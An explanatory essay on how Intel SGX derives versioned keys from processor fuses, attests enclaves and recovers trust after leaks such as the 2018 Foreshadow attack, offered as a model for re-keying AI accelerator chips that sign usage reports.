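# Intel SGX recovery and security version numbers as a model for re-keying AI processors

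## Processor keys, attestation and what recovery means

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor features that isolates part of a program from the rest of the machine. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) presents it as a way to build secure applications even when the developer does not trust the operating system. The related Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates a whole virtual machine. Both depend on secret keys inside the processor, which uses some of them to encrypt data and others to sign statements about itself. People elsewhere check these signatures before they entrust the machine with anything.

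A chip derives these keys from a secret that Intel burned into its fuses at the factory. Intel says that most of the platform can change in service, except for the key fuses and the processor's circuitry. If a key leaks from a chip already in a customer's machine, Intel therefore cannot send the chip a new secret. It can send new low-level code that the chip uses to compute different working keys from the old secret, and it can let outsiders see which chips have made the change.

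Proposals to verify how owners use AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models) rely on reports that the chips sign, and anyone with a leaked signing key could forge such a report. The manufacturer would then face the same problem Intel has faced with SGX, because the chip is in somebody else's building and the manufacturer cannot rewrite its fuses.

### Enclaves, fuses and derived keys

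An enclave is an isolated part of a program that contains both code and data. *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas's independent analysis of the first version of SGX, gives the example of a cloud service that processes medical images. Users upload encrypted images and send the decryption keys only to software inside an enclave. That software decrypts and processes the images, and code outside the enclave receives and stores the encrypted files. The processor prevents the operating system and any device attached to the machine from reading the enclave's memory.

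The protection starts from two root secrets, which are unique to each chip and stored in fuses that the factory can set only once. Intel generates the first, which Costan and Devadas call the provisioning secret, burns it into the chip and keeps a copy in a database. The second is the seal secret, which on their reading is generated inside the chip, so Intel never learns it. But in a support article, Intel says it removes all traces of this secret, which it calls the root seal key, from its systems after burning it into the fuses. This suggests that the key does pass through those systems. Either way, Intel should end up without a copy, though on Intel's account the customer has to trust that Intel deleted it.

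Programs use derived keys instead of working directly with the root secrets. When an enclave requests a key, the processor computes it from the fuses and other inputs, including the key type, the enclave's identity, and the security versions of the software and of the processor's own code. The same inputs always give the same key, even after the machine has been off, and nobody can work back from a derived key to the root secret.

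Enclaves use derived keys for sealing, which means encrypting stored data to a particular chip and enclave. To keep data across a power cut, an enclave requests a sealing key, encrypts the data and passes the result to the operating system, which can store it but not read it. The enclave's author can bind the key to the enclave's exact contents, so that no other program can use it, or to the author's signature, so that a later version of the same program can open the data. Costan and Devadas describe a firmware value used to derive sealing keys, which an owner can clear before selling the computer so that the buyer cannot decrypt sealed data left on the disk.

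Intel implements the more complicated parts of its instruction set, including SGX, partly in microcode, which is low-level code that Intel signs and can update. Microcode belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On Intel's platforms, the TCB includes the processor hardware, the microcode, the system firmware, the BIOS settings and some supporting software. Each updatable component has a security version number (SVN), which its maker raises for fixes that matter for security but not for updates that only add a function. An SGX processor records the versions of its microcode and related firmware in a value called the CPUSVN.

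### One attestation, from the chip to the relying party

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its versions and the software it runs. If a hospital wants to use the image service, it is the relying party, which checks the attestation and decides whether to trust the machine. The steps below follow Costan and Devadas for the work inside the chip, and the manual for Intel's attestation library (Intel, 2025) for the signatures and checks.

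1. While the cloud machine loads the enclave, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code and data that go in. When loading ends, the fingerprint is final.
2. The hospital sends a fresh challenge, so that nobody can answer with a recording of an older attestation.
3. The enclave asks the processor for a report. In it are the fingerprint, the identity of the enclave's author, the security versions of the enclave and the processor, and 64 bytes that the enclave fills as it likes. It can use them for a hash that covers the challenge and the key for a later private connection. Only another enclave on the same machine can check the report in this form.
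4. That other enclave is the quoting enclave, which Intel wrote and signed. It checks the report and signs it with an attestation key. The signed result is a quote, which can leave the machine.
5. The quoting enclave generated the attestation key itself, so the hospital needs a reason to believe in it. A further Intel enclave supplies one: it vouches for the attestation key with a certification key, which the chip derives from its fuses. Intel publishes a certificate with the matching public key.
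6. The hospital checks the signature on the quote, then the signature on the attestation key, then the certificate, back to Intel's root certificate. It also needs Intel's verification collateral, the signed data against which it checks a quote. Intel runs an online service for the certificates, the lists of revoked certificates and the status of each version.
7. If the chain holds, the hospital compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. When they match and the versions are acceptable, it opens an encrypted channel to the enclave and sends the image keys.

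Intel can publish a certificate for a private key that never leaves the chip. This fits Costan and Devadas's account of the provisioning secret, in which Intel kept a copy and can repeat the derivation. The copy makes it practical to recover a chip without returning it to the factory, but it is also a risk. Costan and Devadas point out that a thief who broke into Intel's facilities could derive the provisioning key, though not most of the chip's other keys, because those also depend on the seal secret.

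Intel's library can return nine results at the end of the check. An invalid signature or a revoked certificate is terminal, and Intel tells relying parties not to apply a softer policy of their own. "Out of date" is non-terminal, as are the results for platforms that have every patch but still need a change of settings or enclave code. Intel gives the example of hyper-threading, a feature that lets one processor core run two streams of instructions. Leaving it on can keep a patched machine from getting a clean result. A relying party that wants to follow Intel's strictest policy accepts only the clean result and checks the collateral's expiry dates against a clock it trusts. Other relying parties have to judge whether to accept a non-terminal result.

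Costan and Devadas describe an older scheme in which the chip signed as a member of a group, so that Intel could not trace a signature to one chip. Intel now supports only the attestation scheme described above.

The checks establish only that somebody with the right keys signed the quote. Normally only Intel's own enclaves on a genuine chip have those keys. Someone who obtained the certification key could vouch for software running outside any enclave, and the hospital would unknowingly send its image keys to a forger. A leaked sealing key does more local damage because it exposes data that one enclave, or one author's enclaves, stored on one chip. A leaked root secret is the worst case because its holder can keep computing keys from it.

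### Patching, re-keying, revoking and marking out of date

Intel calls its response to such a flaw TCB recovery. It issues a fix, raises the SVN, certifies the new keys and marks platforms without the fix as out of date. These steps are separate, and a chip can easily have gone through one without the others.

Patching can close a security hole, but it does nothing about keys that someone has already copied. Anati (2016), in the Intel slides *TEE*, explains that makers can patch software and firmware in the field, while faulty hardware stays faulty, although new microcode can work around many hardware faults. In autumn 2024, for instance, Intel disclosed a flaw, INTEL-SA-01079, that affected its third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the remedy is a BIOS update with new microcode, and the fix does not show in attestation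 until the BIOS carries that microcode. A relying party cannot always tell whether a flaw has been patched, because some flaws need changes in the enclave's own code, and Intel provides no collateral that shows whether the enclave's author has made them.

Re-keying gives a deployed chip new working keys that a holder of the old ones cannot compute. When a server takes a microcode update with a higher SVN, the chip uses the new version number to derive new sealing and provisioning keys, as Anati explains, and the quoting enclave gets a new attestation key. Intel uses the term for a different part of its chips, the management engine. In Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow*, a "re-key process" follows a firmware update with a higher SVN, and the update alone does not restore trust. On SGX platforms, too, the operator has more to do after updating the microcode, since Intel lists downloading new certificates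 and downloading new version data as separate steps.

New keys do not undo an earlier theft. A thief who copied both a sealing key and the files it protects can still read those files, and the old certificate still matches the old certification key. Re-keying also assumes that the root secret is safe, which one researcher has disputed. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reported that Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies said he had read the root provisioning key out of an Intel processor and that the root sealing key was compromised too. Intel replied, according to SC Media, that the testers had physical access to systems that lacked the latest mitigations and the recommended write protection. Those conditions affect how many machines are exposed, but if a chip's root secrets have been stolen, a higher version number does not help, because the new keys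 come from the same fuses.

Revocation applies to a single chip. Intel (2020) specifies that each certificate covers one platform at one TCB level, and Intel can put an individual certificate on a signed revocation list. If an operator found that someone had extracted a server's certification key, Intel could list that server's certificate, and relying parties with the current list would then get the terminal result "revoked". Every other chip of the same model would keep its certificate and still have the flaw. Revocation would not give a single-processor server a new key either, because the certification key is derived from the chip's fuses and the TCB level, so the chip computes the same compromised key again if that level is unchanged.

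Revocation also cannot help until someone knows that a key was stolen and which chip it came from. *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post by Elod on Intel's support forum, raised this problem after researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on such keys by people with physical access to the machine. The post asked what Intel supports for a single platform whose certification key has leaked, how long the procedure takes, and when relying parties would start to reject the stolen key. Elod was worried that an attacker could take the key from a second-hand processor months or years before its next owner installs it. The post had no reply in November 2025. The problem it describes is real, but one unanswered forum post hardly proves that Intel lacks a procedure.

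Intel can mark a version out of date for a whole class of machines at once without changing the machines themselves. On 12 August 2025 it published new collateral for the round of fixes it numbers 20. From that day, a relying party that requested the new collateral would see any covered platform without the fixes as out of date, regardless of who owned it or whether a key had leaked. Intel scheduled the collateral to become the default a year later, because an immediate change could shut out a large share of a service's users. Intel also expects some relying parties to accept out-of-date machines for a while, because cloud companies need time to patch their fleets. One of its sample policies tolerates an old version for seven months from that version's date. Intel's library also has a separate code for a revoked TCB level, so Intel can bar a version outright.

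The marking protects against a thief with a stolen certification key in a way that re-keying alone cannot. The certificate for the old key lists the versions it covers, so the thief cannot pass his machine off as a patched one. His forged quotes are reported as out of date, and a relying party that insists on current versions rejects them. A relying party that still accepts old versions, for the sake of customers who have not patched yet, also accepts his quotes.

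## The design Intel shipped: version numbers built into keys, 2013–2016

Intel designed its versioned keys years before it sold a chip that used them. *Technique for Supporting Multiple Secure Enclaves* (Johnson, McKeen and colleagues, 2012), an Intel patent application dating from December 2010, sets out the arithmetic for these keys. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), also at Intel, described the components that let an outsider send secrets to an enclave and let the enclave store them. Intel announced its first processors with SGX in September 2015, according to slides by Anati (2018). The 2013 paper did not explain how a chip gets its attestation key. Intel acknowledged this omission in a notice, reproduced in Firmware Security's *Intel SGX* (2016), and published a companion white paper to supply the explanation.

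Intel's developer manual does not specify the algorithm that derives keys from fuses, so Costan and Devadas reconstructed it from the manual and Intel's papers, slides, and patents. The general design is well supported, but some details come only from the patent application, which describes one way to build the system and does not prove what Intel put in its chips.

### An enclave's version and the processor's version

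A sealing key depends on two security versions. The enclave's author sets one for the enclave, and Intel sets one for the processor.

If the company behind the hospital's image service finds a bug that could leak images, it releases a corrected enclave with a higher security version number. The number is 16 bits long, and Costan and Devadas warn that a large team could use up all 65,536 values if it raised the number at every automatic build.

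The CPUSVN covers the microcode and, according to Anati, several signed modules that protect the machine's start-up and firmware. When Intel fixes a flaw in one of them and the CPUSVN rises, every enclave on the chip gets new sealing keys. When the image company raises its enclave's version number, only that enclave's keys change. Neither company's update fixes flaws in the other's code.

To request a sealing key, an enclave specifies an enclave SVN and a CPUSVN. The processor returns an error if either number is higher than the current one. It accepts lower numbers and computes the key that the older version would have used.

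This check is enough for the enclave's own version number, because the processor applies it and the enclave cannot interfere. It is weaker for the processor's number, because a check performed by the old microcode offers little protection if an attacker has broken that microcode. Intel's design therefore makes the newer key impossible to compute from anything the old microcode holds.

### A chain of five keys

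A toy version shows how this works. Take a chip with room for five microcode versions, numbered 0 to 4, and a hash function H, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The key for the highest version comes from the root secret, and every other key is the hash of the key one version above it:

- K4 comes from the root secret
- K3 = H(K4)
- K2 = H(K3)
- K1 = H(K2)
- K0 = H(K1)

Suppose the chip runs version 2. Each time it starts, a small piece of trusted code reads the root secret and computes K4. It hashes K4 twice to reach K2, erases K4 and K3, and blocks further access to the fuses. The rest of the microcode receives only K2. From K2 it can compute K1 with one hash and K0 with two. Getting K3 would require finding the input that hashes to K2, which is infeasible.

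Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in version 2 and copies K2, and Intel then issues version 3. At the next start, the trusted code hashes K4 only once and passes on K3. The attacker can compute K1 and K0 from K2, so he can read anything the chip sealed under versions 0 to 2 if he also has the files, but he cannot compute K3. The patched chip can hash K3 to get K2, so an enclave can still open files it sealed before the update. If someone reinstalls version 2, the trusted code stops at K2 again, and version 2 cannot open files sealed under K3.

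The key for version v is the top key hashed M − v times, where M is the highest version. A chip at version v computes the key for an older version u by hashing its own key v − u times. Recovery is possible because hashing leads only from newer keys to older ones. If each new key were the hash of the old one, a thief with K2 could compute K3 and K4 before Intel had written those versions. AMD later also used a hash chain for the versioned keys of its server processors.

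The chain also has a fixed length. Once the toy chip reaches version 4, it has no unused key left for a fifth fix.

### From the toy to Intel's scheme

Johnson and colleagues use AES, a standard cipher, where the toy uses a hash. At each step the chip encrypts a fixed constant with the current key, and the output becomes the key for the next version down. Someone who knows the constant and the output still cannot find the key used to encrypt it. In their example, an enclave seals data under microcode version 3, and the machine then updates to version 4. The processor recovers the version 3 key by running one step from the version 4 key.

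They recommend an initial maximum of 32. With that maximum, the chip takes 29 steps at start-up to reach the key for version 3, and 28 to reach the key for version 4. A higher maximum would allow more recoveries over the chip's life but would add steps to every start. They would set the maximum for each type of platform based on how likely patches are and how fast the derivation has to be.

In tutorial slides from June 2015, Intel (2015) shows the same countdown from a maximum version, under the name "Key Recovery Transformation". The slides give the maximum only as a symbol and include a warning that the products were still in design. But Intel announced the first SGX processors only three months later, so the countdown very probably survived into the product. The version numbers did change in size. The application has 64 bits for the processor's and 32 for the enclave's, while Costan and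 Devadas give 128 and 16 for SGX as Intel documented it.

The main difference between Intel's scheme and the toy is that Intel's processor has no single version. Costan and Devadas report, from one of Intel's patents, that the CPUSVN is a row of small numbers, one for each component. This explains why Intel's manual warns that comparing two CPUSVNs as ordinary integers is meaningless. A chip with microcode at version 3 and a start-up module at version 1 should be able to get the keys for microcode 2 with module 1, because neither number is higher than its own. It should not get the keys for microcode 2 with module 2, because its module is only at version 1, even though 31 is larger than 22 when each pair is read as one integer.

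In the design that Johnson and colleagues describe, the start-up sequence runs as follows:

1. The microcode reads the secrets from the fuses, decrypts them and locks the fuses.
2. It runs the countdown to the key for its own version, writes that version into a register and locks that part of the register.
3. The code that loads the next component writes that component's version into the register and locks it in turn. The same happens for each further component.
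4. When an enclave later requests a key, the processor checks that no requested version is higher than the one in the register. It counts down further if the enclave wants an older microcode version, and then mixes all the requested version numbers into the result.

Only the microcode's version goes through the one-way chain in this sequence. For the components above it, the chip relies on the check in step 4. An attacker who copied the chain key for microcode version 2 could therefore combine it with any version numbers for the other components, including ones Intel had not yet issued. Raising a module's number would not shut the attacker out. Intel would have to raise the microcode's number, even if the flaw that exposed the key was elsewhere.

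In the application, Johnson and colleagues also use the lowest key in the chain, the one for version 0, for an identifier that has to stay the same through all updates. Products start at version 1, so no microcode ever runs at version 0, but every version can count down to that key. If the identifier leaked, no later version could replace it.

The processor turns the chain's output into a key that an enclave can use by mixing in further inputs, which depend on the key's purpose. Costan and Devadas describe the four types of key that matter here. The seal secret is the fuse value that, on their reading, Intel never learns, and the owner's value is the firmware setting that a seller can clear before handing over the machine.

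| Key | Processor version | Uses seal secret | Uses owner's value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing key | Current or older | Yes | Yes | Encrypts an enclave's stored data |
| Report key | Current only | Yes | Yes | Lets one enclave check another's report on the same chip |
| Provisioning key | Current or older | No | No | Proves the chip and its version to Intel |
| Provisioning seal key | Current or older | Yes | No | Encrypts the stored attestation key |

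The report key is the exception to backward access. The processor always derives it from the current CPUSVN, so a report that an enclave made before an update fails the check afterwards. Reports are short-lived and a program can make another, but it could not recover stored data if it lost the key.

### Old files on a patched machine

If an update changed the sealing keys and blocked access to the old ones, the image service would lose its stored data whenever Intel fixed the processor. Owners would have a strong reason to put off security updates. With backward access, the service can open its old files after the update and seal them again under the new key. Costan and Devadas describe this migration as the purpose of the version rules, because once the data has moved, an attacker who loads the vulnerable version can't use it to read the new files.

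The program has to keep a record of which version sealed each file. On Intel's support forum, a developer named Anand asked whether he had to retrieve the previous sealing key himself after a BIOS update. Intel's support staff replied that he didn't have to if he used the standard sealing functions, because they store everything the enclave needs to open the file along with the encrypted data. A program that calls the processor's key instruction directly has to store that information itself.

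If the author bound the old sealing key to the enclave's exact contents instead of the author's signature, a corrected enclave cannot use backward access to get that key, whatever its SVN, because its contents have changed. A microcode update does not cause this problem because it leaves the enclave's contents unchanged.

Migration has two weaknesses. Costan and Devadas point out that it does not protect against replay, so whoever controls the disk can give the enclave an out-of-date copy of a sealed file. They consider this acceptable for data that never changes, such as an encryption key, but it would be a serious problem for an account balance. The second weakness follows from the chain itself. A thief who holds an old sealing key can use it to forge files as well as read real ones, and a patched enclave that still accepts files from the old version cannot cryptographically distinguish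 the forgeries. An enclave's author can limit the damage by moving the data promptly and then refusing old files, but the key derivation does not enforce this.

### A new attestation key after an update

A chip with new sealing keys can protect its own files, but a hospital checking it from outside needs a signature that reflects the new version. When SGX launched, that signature came from an older group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). *Enhanced Privacy ID*, by Brickell and Li of Intel (2009), considers how a device such as a processor or graphics chip can prove that a certified manufacturer made it. Giving each device its own key for ordinary signatures would work, but anyone who collected the signatures could then track the device.

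In EPID, Intel sets up a group and uses a master issuing key to admit members. Each member chip has its own private key, but verifiers check every member's signatures against one group public key. Intel explains that a verifier who checks a hundred signatures cannot tell whether they came from a hundred devices or from one device signing a hundred times. Intel says it chose the scheme to protect the user's privacy.

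The attestation key does not exist when the chip leaves the factory. The chip obtains one through a process called provisioning, in which it proves to Intel that it is genuine and shows which version it runs. After a security update it has to repeat the process, because the old attestation key belongs to a group for the old version. Anati's two sets of slides, together with Costan and Devadas's account, give the following sequence:

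1. The machine restarts with the new microcode, and the CPUSVN rises. An Intel program called the provisioning enclave requests the provisioning key for the new version. The processor gives this type of key only to enclaves with a special permission.
2. The provisioning enclave contacts Intel's provisioning server and proves that it has the key. Intel can compute the same key from its copy of the provisioning secret and check the proof, because the derivation uses neither the seal secret nor the owner's value. In a second method, a further Intel enclave derives a private signing key from the provisioning key and signs a statement for the server, which already holds a certificate for the matching public key.
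3. The server decides whether to accept the chip at that version. It can turn away a version with a known vulnerability.
4. The provisioning enclave generates a new private key on the chip and joins the EPID group for the new version. The joining procedure is blinded, which means that Intel admits the key to the group without seeing it.
5. The enclave encrypts the private key with the provisioning seal key and gives it to the operating system to store. Intel cannot decrypt it, because the provisioning seal key depends on the seal secret. The key does not depend on the owner's value, so a buyer of the computer does not have to go through provisioning again.
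6. When a program needs a quote, the quoting enclave decrypts the new attestation key and signs with it.

In the second step, the chain of keys lets outsiders verify a chip's version. Intel cannot rely on the version a chip reports, because compromised microcode could falsify it. But a chip that runs version 2 cannot compute the provisioning key for version 3, so it cannot pass the server's check for version 3. A patched chip could report an older version, since it can compute the old keys, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

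Intel can recognise an individual chip during provisioning, but the blinded procedure prevents it from linking the chip to its later signatures. This privacy makes recovery harder, because signatures made with a stolen private key look like those of every uncompromised chip in the group. EPID has revocation lists, but like those for certificates, they help only after someone discovers the theft. The certificates in the hospital example belong to the later scheme described by Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues, which uses ordinary public-key signatures.

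Intel's support staff told Anand that a background service on the machine obtains the new attestation key automatically, so the owner has little to do. But the machine has to reach Intel's server, and under the original design it often had to restart as well. Intel (2021) explains that if enclaves had run since the machine last started, attestation could not show a new microcode version until the machine restarted.

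In his 2018 slides, Anati distinguishes two delays. The machine is exposed from the discovery of a flaw until its owner installs the fix. It is then safe, but it still signs with the old key until it has gone through provisioning again, and services may reject it in the meantime. According to the slides, Intel's attestation service can report to a relying party in such a case that the chip's group is out of date, and can attach information about what the machine's software needs to correct.

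### When re-keying works

A higher version number restores trust only if the code that Intel may have to replace cannot read the root secret, the update fixes the vulnerability, and relying parties require the new version. Intel can influence all three conditions, but key derivation alone cannot guarantee any of them.

The toy chip is safe at version 2 only because the trusted code erased K4 and K3 and blocked access to the fuses before the rest of the microcode ran. If version 2 could read the root secret, an attacker who broke it would also have every later key. In Johnson and colleagues' design, the code that reads the fuses and runs the countdown is also microcode, and it runs at reset. The protection therefore depends on this code finishing and setting the lock before an attacker can influence anything. A flaw in this code or in the lock would be far worse than one in the microcode that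 runs later.

The application also describes encrypting the fuse contents with a key built into the chip's logic, which makes it harder to extract the secrets with hardware probes. But all chips from the same hardware revision share that key, so the encryption offers little protection against someone who has learned the key from one chip and can read another's fuses. A microcode update also wouldn't help if somebody stole Intel's own copies of the provisioning secrets, since the thief could compute future provisioning keys too.

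The update also has to fix the flaw that exposed K2. If version 3 still has that flaw, the attacker can take K3 in the same way, and the new version number gives relying parties false confidence. A fix may be incomplete, or the same secret may leak through a second flaw that nobody has reported. Neither the chip nor Intel's server can detect either problem from the keys, because a chip derives the same kind of key and passes the same check whether or not the fix works.

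Even after a complete fix, the thief still has working keys for the old version, so the hospital has to reject signatures from the old group. Intel's provisioning server also has to refuse the old version, because otherwise a thief with the provisioning key for version 2 could pose as an unpatched chip and get a new attestation key for the old group. But if the server refuses version 2 immediately, it also refuses every honest owner who has not yet installed the update.

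## Foreshadow and Intel's recovery, 2018

In August 2018, two research teams jointly published *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018), an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's own enclaves. They used the keys to forge attestations that passed as genuine. Intel responded with a TCB recovery.

### What people believed about enclaves in early 2018

Two other attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, had become public on 3 January 2018. Both exploit speculative execution, in which a processor starts work on instructions before it knows whether they should run. If they should not, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in its cache, the fast memory close to the processor core. A program can measure those traces and infer data that it is not allowed to read. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory this way.

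SGX seemed to resist Meltdown. When a program outside an enclave tries to read the enclave's memory, the processor returns a dummy value. Meltdown depends on an error that this kind of read does not cause, so the processor's discarded work could reveal only the dummy value. In February 2018, the *International Business Times* wrote that enclaves "remain protected and completely secure", as quoted in conference slides by Van Bulck and colleagues. In March, the security company Anjuna gave the dummy value as the reason.

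Before Foreshadow, researchers could make an enclave leak only if its own code had a weakness. SGXPectre, an attack from early 2018, used speculative execution but needed particular sequences of instructions in the enclave, which the enclave's author could in theory remove. A careful author could therefore still hope to write a safe enclave, and Intel's own enclaves were the best candidates. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) note in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that experts wrote Intel's enclaves, that nobody had found an obvious security flaw in them, and that they erase sensitive data as soon as possible.

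### What Foreshadow exposed

Researchers at KU Leuven reported the flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018, according to the researchers' *Foreshadow* website. A second team, from the Technion, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and the Australian research group Data61, found it independently and reported it on 23 January. Intel and the researchers disclosed it on 14 August, more than seven months after the first report.

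Intel calls the flaw L1 Terminal Fault, after the L1 cache, a small memory inside each processor core. SGX encrypts enclave data in main memory, but the L1 cache holds it decrypted so that the core can use it. On a vulnerable chip, a program outside the enclave could use speculative execution to recover data from this cache before the processor substituted the dummy value.

Foreshadow worked even if the enclave itself had no flaw. The basic attack ran from an ordinary program without administrator rights, so another customer on the same cloud machine could in principle carry it out. An attacker who controlled the operating system could read an enclave's entire memory, even if the enclave was not running.

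Van Bulck and colleagues tried the attack on two of Intel's enclaves. The first was the launch enclave, which controls which other enclaves may start. They used its secrets to start production enclaves that Intel had not authorised. They also took the sealing key from the quoting enclave, which protects that enclave's stored data, including the chip's attestation key. They decrypted the attestation key and used it to sign quotes for software running outside any enclave. They report that Intel's attestation service approved these counterfeit quotes.

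With such a quote, an attacker could have intercepted, read and changed everything sent between the hospital and the real enclave. The researchers also used a stolen sealing key to decrypt an enclave's stored data, alter it and reseal it, and the enclave could not detect the change.

Intel's own list of vulnerable products shows the extent of the SGX flaw better than the researchers' accounts, which name few of the machines they used. Intel's *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018) lists the sixth, seventh and eighth generations of Core processors and two families of Xeon E3 server processors. The sixth generation included the first chips with SGX, so customers had been using vulnerable chips for almost three years. While investigating the original report, Intel also found two variants of the attack. One targets operating systems, and the other lets one virtual machine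 read data that belongs to another. Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow-NG*, confirmed the operating system attack on a machine with an Intel i7-6820HQ processor. Intel rated the SGX flaw 7.3 out of 10 for severity and each variant 6.5.

Nobody could tell how many keys others had taken in those three years. The researchers warn on the *Foreshadow* site that the attack leaves no traces in typical log files, and that an attacker with full control of the machine could probably alter the logs anyway.

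### One stolen key among millions

The researchers could damage trust in every chip by breaking into just one, because SGX still used EPID's anonymous group signatures. *CacheQuote*, a Firmware Security post that reproduces the abstract of a paper on another 2018 SGX attack, notes that EPID is designed to hide which machine produced a quote, even from the service that verifies it.

Suppose a thief copies the attestation key of one chip in a group of a million, then writes a program that imitates an SGX machine and runs a thousand copies of it with that key. Every quote is valid for the group, and a relying party cannot tell the copies from a thousand genuine chips. Van Bulck and colleagues therefore say that the extracted keys affect millions of devices, although the researchers did not attack that many.

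According to Intel's specification, its attestation service checks three lists for revoked signers. Each list relies on different information, and Foreshadow left Intel without most of it.

- The private-key list contains stolen keys, and the service rejects any signature made with one of them. Intel needs the key itself to put it on the list. But the blinded joining procedure keeps members' private keys from Intel, so it depends on a thief publishing the key or a researcher handing it over. The Foreshadow researchers could supply the keys they had extracted, but not keys that somebody else had taken from other chips.
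- The signature list contains signatures that Intel attributes to a stolen key. In Brickell and Li's scheme, a chip has to prove that it did not make any of the listed signatures, and whoever holds the stolen key cannot do so. Someone must first recognise a forged quote, however, and these forgeries carried valid signatures. A listing also shuts out the honest owner of the chip from which the thief copied the key.
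- The group list bars an entire group. Intel does not have to know which key leaked, but it also rejects every honest chip that still signs as a member.

The anonymity was slightly less complete than the example suggests. A relying party registered with Intel for either "linkable" or "unlinkable" signatures, and for linkable ones the service could return a pseudonym for the signer. A company that expected one customer per machine might then notice a thousand customers with the same pseudonym. Linkable signatures therefore made large-scale forgery easier to notice, but they would not identify the chip or expose a thief who used the key only once.

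After Foreshadow, Intel could act against particular keys only if someone found them. Otherwise it had to act against whole groups, which was tolerable only because honest owners could install the update and join a new group.

### What Intel changed on the chip

The new microcode closed the leak by emptying the L1 cache. Weisse and colleagues explain that the processor now clears the cache whenever execution leaves an enclave and at the end of the SGX instructions that the operating system uses to manage enclave memory. A program that runs on the core afterwards finds no enclave data in the cache. Protecting SGX required no changes to the operating system, but protecting against the two related variants did.

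Intel said in its guidance on the flaw that it would invoke the TCB recovery process, and that the same microcode update changed the SVN and gave enclaves new sealing and attestation keys. Because the key derivation was one-way, a thief with the old keys could not compute the new ones. Anjuna warned that data stored before the update could remain accessible to someone who reverted the microcode, so enclaves had good reason to reseal their old files promptly.

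As with later SGX fixes, the new microcode counted in attestation only if the BIOS loaded it. An Intel support article describes a customer who had installed the latest microcode through Linux and still got an "out of date" result. The owner had to wait for a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer, so recovery also depended on a company other than Intel.

Intel had begun distributing the microcode before it disclosed the flaw. eWEEK's *Intel SGX at Risk From Foreshadow Speculative Execution Attack* (2018) quotes Intel as saying that updates "released earlier this year" addressed the problem, together with operating system updates that became available on the day of disclosure. Intel's advisory identifies the earlier release as INTEL-SA-00115. Some machines therefore probably had the fix, and perhaps the new keys, before their owners knew why they needed them. Delivering re-keying through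 ordinary updates let Intel start without telling attackers where to look.

It is less clear whether Intel had already carried out a recovery for Spectre in 2018. Intel does not mention one in its Foreshadow advisory, and a microcode release alone does not show that the attestation service started to treat older versions differently. Intel wrote a separate attestation document for each SGX recovery between 2018 and 2020, so there may have been a recovery before Foreshadow in 2018. The Foreshadow recovery is the first in the record here to follow a documented theft of attestation keys.

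### What the attestation service told relying parties

Relying parties sent each quote to the Intel Attestation Service, a web API that checked the EPID signature for them and returned a signed report. Intel says in the specification that the service verifies only the platform, and that the relying party has to check which enclave is running. Intel planned to close the service on 2 April 2025, by which time the company offered other ways to attest.

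After the recovery, the answer depended on the microcode and on whether hyper-threading was on.

| State of the machine | Answer | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| New microcode loaded by the BIOS, hyper-threading off | OK | The fix was in place and the chip had joined the new group |
| New microcode loaded by the BIOS, hyper-threading on | Configuration needed | The fix was in place, but a program on the same core might still read enclave data |
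| Old microcode, or new microcode loaded only by the operating system | Group out of date | The signature was valid, but the chip signed for an old version |

The service could also report that Intel had revoked a group, a result that a relying party could hardly accept. A user named Elephant posted Intel's definition of "group out of date" on the company's support forum. It means that the signature has passed the check and the platform's version is old, but Intel has not revoked the platform because nobody has identified it as compromised. The relying party then decides whether to trust the quote.

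This definition offered little reassurance after Foreshadow. The attack left almost no evidence, so a platform could be compromised without anyone identifying it. A forger with a stolen old key would have received the same response as an uncompromised machine that had missed the update.

There is some doubt about whether Intel revoked the old EPID groups or only marked them as out of date. Anjuna wrote that Intel had invalidated the old group and that the attestation service no longer authorised it. If Intel had put the group on its revocation list, relying parties would not have had to decide whether to accept it. But Intel's support article describes an out-of-date result for machines without the proper microcode, which suggests that Intel usually marked groups rather than revoking them. Anjuna may have meant only that old groups no longer got a clean result.

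It is also unclear when the service began to mark old machines. Intel's advisory gives a release date of 14 August 2018 but no start date for the marking, and Intel began putting attestation dates in its security advisories only in 2021. If the service delayed the marking to give owners time to patch, relying parties that had no way to ask for a stricter check would have kept getting clean results for forged quotes from old groups during the delay.

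### The hyper-threading caveat

Emptying the cache when an enclave stops does not help while the enclave is still running. With hyper-threading on, an attacker's program can run on the other half of the same core and share the L1 cache with the enclave. The researchers had demonstrated Foreshadow in this arrangement before the update, but by 14 August Weisse and colleagues had not repeated the experiment on patched machines, so they could not say whether it still worked. Intel said the microcode fully mitigated the SGX flaw with hyper-threading off, but that an attack from the other half of the core remained possible with it on.

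Intel added the hyper-threading setting to attestation rather than making the microcode disable SGX on machines with hyper-threading on. Relying parties could then reject those machines if they thought the risk too high. Intel also made the chip derive different keys depending on the setting, so if an enclave seals data with hyper-threading off, it cannot decrypt that data with hyper-threading on. This stops an attacker from waiting until an enclave has stored its secrets under the safer setting and then switching hyper-threading on to expose them. An owner who switches it on for speed also loses access to the sealed data, at least until he switches it off again.

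A relying party can learn from a higher SVN that the chip has received a fix, but this fix worked fully only with a setting that the owner controlled in the BIOS. Intel therefore made that setting an input to the key derivation, although it was not a version number. This made the setting visible to relying parties and separated data stored under its different values.

Weisse and colleagues thought that leaving the choice to relying parties would be hard on companies that send secrets to consumers' computers. These companies would have to persuade people with no technical knowledge to turn off hyper-threading in the BIOS. That would slow down the whole computer, including its enclaves. Intel had advertised performance gains of up to 30 per cent when it introduced hyper-threading, though the actual loss depends on the program. A service with millions of customers would probably accept "configuration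 needed" and the remaining risk, while a hospital that rents a few servers could insist on the clean result.

### Did the recovery work?
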